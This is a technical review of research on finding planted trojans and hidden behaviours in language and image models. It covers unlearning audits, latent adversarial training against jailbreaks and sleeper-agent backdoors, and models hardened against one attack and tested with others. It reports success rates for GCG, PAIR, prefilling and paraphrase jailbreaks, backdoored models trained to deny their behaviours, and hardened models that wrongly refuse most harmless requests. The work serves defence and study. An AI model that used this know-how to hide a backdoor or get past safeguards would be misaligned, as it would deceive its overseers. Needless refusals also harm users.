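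A model may learn to respond to more than the exact trigger planted in it. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases on up to 97% of prompts. A search that returned "Barack Obama" would have come close to what the model had learned, even though it matched none of the planted phrases.

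Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner avoids searching for triggers from scratch. It gets a model to reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training, and reconstructs the trigger from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output trojans and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The method also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of this when they tried the method on one of their own trojans.

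In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ. One trojan responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the method ranked related prompts near the top of a pool of 5,180. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The method compares activations but never changes them, so everything it flags is a real prompt. The pool must contain prompts close to the trigger in meaning, though they don't have to match it exactly. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them.

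### Different representations, different finds

In an earlier experiment, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared nine feature-synthesis tools on 12 trojans planted in an image classifier. Four trojans were triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley face, four by a visual style applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork. A feature-synthesis tool creates or assembles an image, or part of one, that pushes the classifier toward a chosen answer. If the tool works well, the result should resemble the trigger.

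Casper and colleagues showed the results to 1,000 people. Nine groups of 100 each saw the output of one tool, and another 100 people saw the output of all nine. Participants had to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No group that saw only one tool's output averaged more than 50% correct.

Two of the tools show the effect of representation especially clearly. Both search for an image that maximises the classifier's score for the target class, but one builds the image from wave patterns of different frequencies, while the other uses a small neural network that computes the colour at each point. The wave version was among the worst tools and the network version among the best. Wave patterns can express any image, including the trigger, but the representation affected which images the search tended to find.

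The other successful tools either searched the internal settings of an image generator, which favours realistic features, or selected pieces of natural photographs. Different tools worked on different trojans, in ways that Casper and colleagues found hard to predict. People who saw the output of all nine tools did best overall, though the difference was not statistically significant.

None of the tools reliably revealed the style trojans. These trojans worked on 82% to 100% of images, compared with 31% to 43% for trojans triggered by ordinary objects, so weak planting can't explain the failure. Most of the tools produce a patch, while a style affects the whole image. But TABOR, which could change the whole image for these trojans, also failed.

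In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with language models. They used four training recipes to plant each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, which gave 56 models. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

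With ordinary chat, a kind of free-form search, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. Having the model continue plain text, write the user's messages, or continue a reply already begun for it made no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself. When a second model supplied varied inputs for these three techniques, the success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The agent could have written such inputs itself, so most of the earlier failures were search misses.

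Giving the agent fixed starting points changed which behaviours it found. In one condition, it could read conversations from Petri, an auditing program that expands 106 prepared scenarios into full conversations. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, the agent recognised the model that gives in to users even when they are wrong. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Petri's conversations run over several turns, which helps with the first behaviour, but most of its scenarios involve serious sabotage. The agent also relied on Petri's reports and asked only about a third as many questions of its own.

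Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessions, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models given the stronger training. None of these tools revealed one behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, it found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two models, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

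### Failures known to be absent

One activation tool in *AuditBench*, which steered the models toward honesty, reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often produced confessions to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms more systematically in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer knows something, such as a copyrighted book. Earlier researchers had used embedding-space attacks to check whether the information was gone, reasoning that if an attack can draw out a fact, the model must still contain it.

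Chen and colleagues used made-up facts about fictional authors, which the original Llama models could not have seen in training. They compared the original models, versions trained on the facts, and trained versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they optimised free vectors, or soft tokens, to make the model give the correct answer. If 3,000 steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. The table shows the average number of vectors needed.

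| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on the facts, then unlearned | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The attack drew out the answers about as easily from models that had never seen them as from models that had, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The number of vectors needed is a coarse measure and varied widely between questions, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but it would be of little use to a tester with only one model to check.

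Chen and colleagues also made the models output random characters, which no model could have learned. One vector was enough to force 150 characters, and ten could force more than 400. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, far more than the about 980 bits needed to encode 150 characters chosen from a set of 94. The attack can therefore store the answer in the vector and have the model output it.

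A search over text has much less room to force arbitrary outputs. There are about 10^296 random strings of 150 characters, but only 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. If the model always picks the most likely token, each suffix yields one output, so suffixes alone could force at most one in 10^206 of the strings. This limit doesn't apply to short outputs. There are only about 10^59 strings of 30 characters, roughly the length of a planted command in the Trojan Detection Challenge, so finding a suffix that forces such a command isn't good evidence that somebody planted it.

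The problem with the embedding-space audits comes from giving the search the answer as its target. Schwinn and colleagues' attack on the Harry Potter model used the same vectors for every quiz question and targeted only a scripted opening. This gave it much less opportunity to insert the answers, so Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show that the answers it recovered were false alarms. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned about Harry Potter would show whether the answers came from the model or the attack.

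### Planted failures and natural ones

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real debugging could be much harder than their benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small part of the model that is relatively easy to interpret. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, searches that started from a known trigger for one output could force an unrelated output much faster, sometimes in only one to three rounds. A tester looking for a natural failure would have no known triggers to start from.

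The training recipe can affect the success rate as much as the search does. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with the stronger training, although the 14 behaviours were the same. On the harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A miss rate measured with one recipe may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate with another recipe, or for behaviours that arise by accident.

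Planted failures can also be stranger than natural ones. A remark on investing has no obvious connection to a computer command, so a free-form search based on reasoning about what might go wrong has nothing to guide it. The organisers had also trained the models to resist the standard searches. A natural weakness, such as complying too readily with claimed authority, might be much easier for a language model to predict.

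Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find solutions that already existed in an ordinary GPT-2, so they didn't need to plant any. But brute force can only find solutions common enough to turn up in about a million tries, and the target outputs were harmless. Rarer failures might be harder for a gradient search to find, or no harder if the gradient points toward them.

A search that misses most known failures of one kind is clearly unreliable on that kind, but a search that finds them all has only passed what *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a follow-up to the image experiment, calls a "basic sanity check". Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous trojans to depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words, and none of their 800 models contains a trojan of that type.

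## Latent adversarial training and failures nobody foresaw

Planted failures let researchers check a search's output against the right answer. A less direct test is to train a model on what the search finds. In latent adversarial training (LAT), researchers search for changes to a model's activations that make the model fail, and train it to behave correctly despite them. If the trained model also resists attacks not used in training, the search may have covered failures that nobody foresaw.

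### The hypothesis

Ordinary adversarial training uses attacks on the model's input and tends to fix only failures that resemble those attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), a language model with a trojan that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove the trojan and could strengthen it. If none of the attacks contains the trigger, training never corrects the model's response to it.

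Casper and colleagues hypothesise that failures that are hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger through the activations. A model has an enormous number of possible inputs, but its representations become more compressed and abstract from layer to layer, so many different inputs may cause a failure through similar activations.

The invented model's trojan needs 20 exact tokens. Once the early layers have recognised the string, some signal in the later activations has to switch off the refusal. An activation-space search might produce that signal without the string, and training could then teach the model to refuse anyway. If the ship's captain persona works through the same signal, the training would fix that failure too. But the signal may lie outside the search's bound, or the search may mostly explore states that no prompt produces.

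Casper and colleagues want the model to withstand trojans, jailbreaks and other inputs that the developer didn't anticipate. They aren't trying to protect it from people who can edit its activations.

### Two training objectives

As before, *f* is the part of the model before the chosen layer and *g* the part after it. Each training example has an input *x*ᵢ and a correct output *y*ᵢ. Adversarial training on inputs solves

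min over *θ* of Σᵢ max over *δ*ᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ)

and latent adversarial training solves

min over *θ* of Σᵢ max over *δ*ᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and each *δ*ᵢ has a norm of at most *ε*. The inner search makes the loss as high as it can, and training then lowers it. The only difference is where *δ*ᵢ enters. With text, input training of this kind adds *δ*ᵢ to the embeddings, because nobody can add a small number to a word.

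In practice, the two operations alternate. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a comparison defence, runs 16 steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation and then updates the model four times.

Both objectives above are untargeted, meaning that the search only pushes the model away from the correct output. A targeted search instead chooses *δ* to minimise

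*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *ỹ*)

where *ỹ* is a specific bad output, such as a harmful answer. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues used both directions at once. If *H* is the probability of the harmful answer and *R* that of the refusal, the search minimises −log *H* − log(1 − *R*), and training minimises

−log *R* − log(1 − *H*)

Suppose a perturbation raises *H* to 0.8 and lowers *R* to 0.1. The training loss is then 2.3 + 1.6 = 3.9. If training lowers *H* to 0.05 and raises *R* to 0.9 under the same perturbation, the loss falls to 0.16. A further term, calculated on unperturbed harmless requests, keeps the model useful.

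Targeted training requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can protect against unknown triggers but not against wholly unknown behaviours. Untargeted training needs only correct outputs, but its search may find only errors that matter little, such as gibberish. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3 8B, untargeted training did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

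*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) adapts LAT to make models robust to reworded prompts, another case where nobody can list the relevant inputs in advance.

### Unforeseen attacks on three tasks

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in each model, then trained it further on data without trojan examples, using input perturbations, latent perturbations or random latent perturbations. None of the three methods involved training on the attacks used for testing.

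Making a model more resistant to attacks often worsens its ordinary performance, so Casper and colleagues plotted resistance against performance for many checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures form a frontier, and a larger area under it means better trade-offs.

The first model was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with eight trojans like those in the feature-synthesis experiment. Small patches triggered four of them, and natural features triggered the other four. Casper and colleagues also tested 18 types of attack that they had held out of training. Every checkpoint on the frontiers came from LAT. Its gain in area was 68% greater than input training's for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, but only 1.5% greater for the natural-feature trojans. This last difference may be small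 because clean photographs already include natural features with correct labels, which would help every method remove those trojans.

Most checkpoints from adversarial training on inputs resisted the 18 held-out attacks less well than the classifier did before that training. The training attacks made tiny changes to many pixels, and learning to withstand them apparently made the classifier more sensitive to other kinds of change.

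The second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, classified whether a text described someone being injured. Each of its eight trojans was a single mislabeled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data. The test attacks were texts that people had written to fool such classifiers. LAT's gain in area was only 1.1% greater than embedding-space training's for these attacks and 1.0% greater for the trojans, and LAT didn't perform best at every point on the frontier.

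The choice of layer could account for a difference that small. Casper and colleagues compared layers using the same human-written attacks as in the main test and found that the third layer worked best. A developer preparing for attacks that nobody has foreseen can't choose a layer this way.

The third model was Llama 2 7B-Chat. Casper and colleagues trained it on a mixture of desirable and undesirable replies, plus eight trojans that each linked a keyword to a nonsensical sentence. They then trained it on desirable replies only, and measured how well it forgot the rest. They did this with two datasets and the same eight trojans:

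| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable replies | Removing trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Input training better |

Which method removed trojans best thus depended on the choice of clean data, even though that data was unrelated to the trojans. With some settings, training with input, latent or random perturbations entrenched the trojans further, as in the sleeper-agent result. Random perturbations involve no adversarial search, so the search can't be the only cause. Casper and colleagues didn't test any jailbreaks, and they found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than input-space adversarial training.

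### Known behaviour, unknown trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks. They started with refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusing over giving harmful answers, and added attacks on the embeddings and four later layers. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of answered harmful requests. In this test, GCG strengthened them further.

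| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The two attacks that still worked most often, prefilling and PAIR, both use readable text. The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's rate against the original model was 8.9% with one judge and 54% with a second, though the training methods ranked similarly under both.

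An experiment on Llama 2 7B-Chat separates the contribution of the later layers from that of the embeddings, which the table doesn't do. Refusal training with embedding attacks alone cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 1.9% and PAIR's from 17.7% to 3.0%. Attacking the later layers as well gave the best robustness on average, but only a few percentage points remained to be gained.

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared LAT with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that uses suffixes found by GCG. R2D2 cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to 0.7%, lower than embedding training did. But PAIR succeeded 6.5% of the time and prefilling 7.3%, compared with 3.0% and 4.3% after embedding training. This matches the hypothesis's prediction that training on one kind of input attack helps most against that kind.

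R2D2 also needs far more computation than LAT because it has to search for suffixes throughout training. It needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while the LAT version needed nine times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes reducing computation further by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the neurons judged most important. This search can't find failures that work only through the omitted neurons.

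Some jailbreaks still worked on the hardened Llama 3. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand that got it to explain how to make an incendiary weapon by presenting the request as a question about school history. The prompt and the idea behind it are ordinary, and a free-form search could easily have produced the prompt.

For trojans, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted secret keywords. Each model gives harmful answers when its keyword is in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a defender knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but not the keyword. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. Some runs used DPO alone, and others combined it with LAT. Half of the runs also included keywords guessed by a team that had tried to recover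 the real ones.

A separate model scored the harmlessness of the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. With the keyword present, the original models' replies averaged −8.6. The table gives the averages after training for four of the five models.

| Training | Keyword unknown | Guessed keywords added |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| DPO with LAT | 2.0 | 2.7 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the trojan stronger and left the score at −12.7, while LAT with guessed keywords raised it to 2.4. DPO with guessed keywords, the closest equivalent here to adversarial training on inputs, helped much less than LAT without guessed keywords.

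LAT weakened the trojans but did not erase them. The same four LAT models averaged 4.1 on prompts without the keyword, about two points higher than with it. In the worst case, the keyword still lowered the score from 3.9 to 0.0, about half the drop it had caused in the original model.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they didn't test it on Hubinger and colleagues' models. The five trojans they did test respond to fixed keywords, whereas the sleeper agent responds to information about the date, which a prompt can convey in many ways. The defender in their tests also had a large collection of harmful text to use as targets. Someone who suspects a trojan but doesn't know what it does would have to use untargeted LAT, and the evidence that it works against trojans in text generators is mixed.

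Another experiment tested whether LAT removes an ability or only hides it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained it repeatedly on just two examples of that material. The retraining recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with LAT. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model after LAT.

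### How the training changes refusal

Mishra and colleagues' steering tests showed that an activation-space attack can still break models hardened with LAT. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how LAT changes a model's activations. They compared the ordinary Llama 2 7B-Chat with two versions trained using Casper and colleagues' untargeted method, one with perturbations to the embeddings and one with perturbations at the fourth layer.

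Abbas and colleagues computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences vary most. In the LAT model, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance (54% and 20%). In the other two models, the first direction accounted for 49% and 44%, and the second for only about 5% in each. LAT therefore concentrated refusal in two directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal across more.

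They also calculated a refusal direction for each model and removed it from the activations. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Ordinary model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

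Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to an attack built from its own activations. In the first column, the LAT model does refuse least, although its difference from the ordinary model is within the statistical error. But each row of that column uses a different direction, so the results depend on both the strength of the attack and the resistance of the model. When the same direction is removed from all three models, as in the other two columns, the LAT model refuses most often. It refuses least in the first column because its own direction is the most effective one to remove from any of the models. The high figure for embedding training probably also reflects the direction used, since that model did much worse against the other two directions.

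Training can make a model harder to attack while making its refusal mechanism easier to locate, though this result comes from one model and one attack method.

### What better resistance says about the search

LAT reduces the success of attacks that weren't used in training, but this doesn't show that its search found the failures those attacks exploit. The training could also have acted as a regularizer, making the model less sensitive to small disturbances in general, as adding noise to the training data does. Or the model could have started to refuse risky-looking requests more often, in which case nearly every attack would fail.

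Casper and colleagues' use of random perturbations tests the regularizer explanation. If general smoothing were enough, random perturbations should work as well as adversarial ones of the same norm. They didn't for the image classifier, where no checkpoint trained with random perturbations reached a frontier. In text classification, LAT outperformed random perturbations over only part of the range.

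Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, ran a similar control on image classifiers that had already gone through adversarial training on inputs. They found that these classifiers were still easy to fool through small changes to their inner layers. They then trained them briefly in three ways and measured their accuracy on attacked images:

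| Dataset | More input training | Random latent noise added | Latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 47.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 54.6% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| MNIST | 93.8% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

Noise made almost no difference on four of the five datasets, while latent attacks helped on all five. The classifiers had already trained on the kind of attack used in the tests, so this is evidence about resistance to a familiar attack.

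Random noise is a weak opponent, however. For a small change *δ* to the activations *h*,

*L*(*h* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*h*) + ∇*L* · *δ*

An adversarial *δ* of norm *ε* points along the gradient and raises the loss by *ε*‖∇*L*‖. A random *δ* of the same norm is almost at right angles to the gradient. If it has *d* components, it typically changes the loss by only *ε*‖∇*L*‖/√*d*, which is 1/64 of the adversarial effect when *d* is 4,096. It also lowers the loss as often as it raises it. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) uses this geometry to argue that noise only smooths a model in general, while adversarial training strengthens it where it is weakest.

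The control therefore shows that the direction of the perturbation matters, but not that it has to match a failure some input could trigger. Any perturbation that raises the loss as much as LAT's might train the model just as well.

Making the noise larger doesn't give a neutral control either, because random noise as large as the activation itself is an attack, and a model can learn to resist it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors with the same norm as the activation vector, at one layer at a time, before each new token. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this produced an unsafe reply to 96% of 100 harmful requests at one layer or another, and to 41% at the most vulnerable layer. A gradient-based perturbation reached 82% at its best layer. Training on the random perturbations reduced their average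 success rate from 57% to 22% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 35% to 28% on the 8-billion-parameter one.

A closer test would keep the adversarial search but direct it at something other than harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained the model on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", where the correct response is to disagree. The search perturbs the activations to make the model agree, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. On Qwen3-8B, the method cut the success of plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero, even though the training data contained no harmful requests.

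Merzouk and colleagues suspect that bad character traits and harmful compliance share some structure inside the model. But they also tried reversing the correct responses, shuffling them at random, and using traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All three versions could eventually lower attack success too, but they severely reduced the model's general ability. At the point where 5% of plain harmful requests still succeeded, the original version scored at least 19% higher than the others on a short test of general knowledge. The choice of statements therefore mainly affected how much ability the model lost, and a low attack success rate alone is weak evidence of which failures the search had found.

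An earlier paper on the same method, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. After Llama 3 8B was trained on reversed responses, most attacks worked better than on the untrained model. TAP's success rate rose from 26% to 38%, whereas normal training lowered it to 6%. Le and colleagues conclude that the traits matter, not just the training procedure. The disagreement is unresolved because the two papers used different models and somewhat different traits, and the reversed version in the later paper may have needed longer training before attacks began to fail.

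The evidence is stronger that some of the resistance comes from the models refusing more requests. Merzouk and colleagues gave their models 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the version trained on personality statements 66%, and a version trained with standard LAT 99%. Le and colleagues found refusal rates of 99.6% for LAT on Llama 3 8B, but also 97.3% for the personality method. On Llama 2, LAT lowered the model's score on a set of harmless prompts from 0.78 to 0.13 and its accuracy on school mathematics from 24% to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their LAT models answered 96% to nearly 100% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The 1,000 requests are harder because their compilers chose ones that models wrongly refuse, but that doesn't explain the drop in mathematics accuracy.

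An attack can also have a low success rate because it no longer suits the model. After a short round of the personality training, Mistral 7B still answered 33% of harmful requests with no attack. GCG's success rate fell to 3% and AutoPrompt's to 1%, while PAIR still succeeded 25% of the time and TAP 17%. Harmful requests worked about ten times as often without a GCG suffix as with one, so the training seems to have made strange suffixes counterproductive. A report based on GCG alone would have missed failures that plain requests trigger.

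Looking at what the search finds gives more direct evidence. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does this for classifiers. For each class, it calculates the smallest activation change that moves any clean input into that class. If one class needs a change of unusual size, the method takes that class to be the trojan's target and trains the model against the change. The search identifies the trojan's target class but not its trigger, and it assumes there is only one such class.

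Kumari and colleagues found a change in activations that made an image classifier fail, then searched for a slightly altered image that produced nearly the same activations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 92.5% for a standard attack on the pixels. On two other datasets, the two attacks were about equally strong. Finding an input that matches the activations is much easier with images than with text because pixels can change by small amounts. The nearest equivalent for language models, Cakar and colleagues' search for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction, produced almost no harmful answers in short runs.

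## Models hardened against one kind of attack and tested with others

Latent adversarial training is one case of a wider experimental design, in which researchers harden several copies of a model, each against attacks from a different search, and then test every copy with all the searches. If a copy trained against suffix attacks resists them but still answers rewritten harmful requests, the suffix search did not expose those failures during training.

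An attack may still work on a hardened model because the search used in training couldn't represent it, because the search could represent it but didn't find it, or because the search found it and the training didn't fix it. Running the same search again on the hardened model helps rule out the last explanation. If it still finds attacks that work, the training was too weak for the other results to be good evidence of what the search missed.

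### Suffixes, paraphrases and embeddings

The broadest set of these tests is in *MIXAT* (2025). Many of them use Zephyr-7B, an open model with so little safety training that it answered 85% of plainly worded harmful requests. The hardened versions are:

- R2D2, trained on GCG suffixes. According to *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced it, the method keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves eight of them with five rounds of GCG at each training step.
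- A version trained on persuasive paraphrases. A language model rewrites each request using one of 40 listed strategies, which combines free-form text with a template-like list.
- CAT, trained on small changes to the embeddings of the request.
- Two versions of LAT, which preserve the model's ordinary behaviour in different ways. One penalises departures from the original model (KL), and the other trains on ordinary conversations (SFT).
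- MIXAT, which paraphrases about half of the requests and then searches for embedding changes around the result.

The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. The at-least-one rate counts a request if the model answered it in any of seven tests: the plain request, the four attacks shown, AutoDAN and a set of published human-written jailbreaks. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model still answered.

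| Trained on | GCG | Paraphrases | TAP | PAIR | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 85% | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Activation changes (LAT, KL) | 45% | 62.5% | 85% | 85% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
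| Activation changes (LAT, SFT) | 20% | 30% | 30% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases with embedding changes (MIXAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MIXAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and the paraphrase-trained model each resist the attack they were trained against but fail on most requests under the other model's training attack. Both have an at-least-one rate of 77.5%. A developer who tested either model only with its own training attack would have thought it almost secure.

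With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The gap between 0% and 65% is far too large to be chance. But R2D2 started from the Mistral 7B base model instead of Zephyr and had a different training program, so its row differs from the others in more than the attack.

A cleaner comparison in *MIXAT* uses Zephyr and the same training program throughout:

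| Training attacks | GCG | Paraphrases | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding changes only | 12.5% | 47.5% | 75% | 45.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both, in separate batches | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Embedding changes around paraphrases | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 93.6% |

Training on paraphrases and embedding changes in separate batches covers the paraphrases of a request and small embedding changes around the original wording. The version in the last row covers small embedding changes around every paraphrase, which is a much larger set. Its training included no GCG suffixes, yet GCG succeeded only 2.5% of the time, compared with 55% against the model trained on paraphrases alone. It also answered almost as many harmless requests, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the improvement.

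Reachable sets don't explain it either. CAT lets each embedding move by at most 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of that length at right angles to each other are about 19 times as far apart, so such small changes will rarely turn one word into another. They also can't add a suffix. Suffixes and paraphrases therefore both lie outside the region that CAT searches, but its protection carries over well to suffixes and poorly to paraphrases. This may be because a suffix, like a small embedding change, leaves the request's wording in place, while a paraphrase replaces it.

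The results on Llama 3 8B show the same split. There is no R2D2 version of this model.

| Trained on | GCG | Paraphrases | TAP | PAIR | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 47.5% | 45% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Paraphrases | 52.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 22.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 7.5% | 30% | 47.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
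| Activation changes (LAT, released model) | 0% | 22.5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 63.6% |
| Paraphrases with embedding changes (MIXAT) | 22.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40.0% |
| MIXAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% | 47.6% |

Training on paraphrases gave no protection against GCG, and training on embedding changes gave none against TAP or PAIR.

The combined method also made the model less useful. MIXAT's Llama 3 refused 60% of the harmless requests, and its conversation score fell from 73.3 to 55.6, though its general knowledge score fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%. On Zephyr, the SFT version of LAT had the lowest at-least-one rate of the models trained on a single kind of attack. However, its accuracy on easy science questions dropped from 81% to 32%, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

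### Does embedding training protect against text?

The results for CAT seem to contradict the paper that introduced it, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained five small models against embedding attacks and concluded that this also protects against text attacks. Their training needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2's. In a control, the same kind of fine-tuning without attacks hardly changed GCG's success rate, so the embedding attacks were responsible for the improvement.

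The two papers report similar results for suffix attacks. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 5% to 17.5% of requests after CAT. The papers' results differ for attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, partly because *MIXAT* used stronger tests. Xhonneux and colleagues used one such attack, PAIR. After CAT, its success rate fell from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr, but only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral 7B, and it stayed at 40% on Phi-3 Mini. *MIXAT* added TAP and persuasive paraphrases, each of which succeeded on about 40% of requests to the CAT version of Zephyr.

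The choice of metric widens the disagreement. Xhonneux and colleagues scored each attack separately. An at-least-one rate instead counts the requests on which any of the attacks succeeds, so it is never lower than the highest separate rate and can be as high as the sum of the separate rates. For CAT on Zephyr, the highest separate rate was 42.5% and the at-least-one rate was 70%, so the attacks succeeded on partly different requests. The at-least-one rate is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it also rises with the number of attacks, as a success rate rises with the number of responses sampled.

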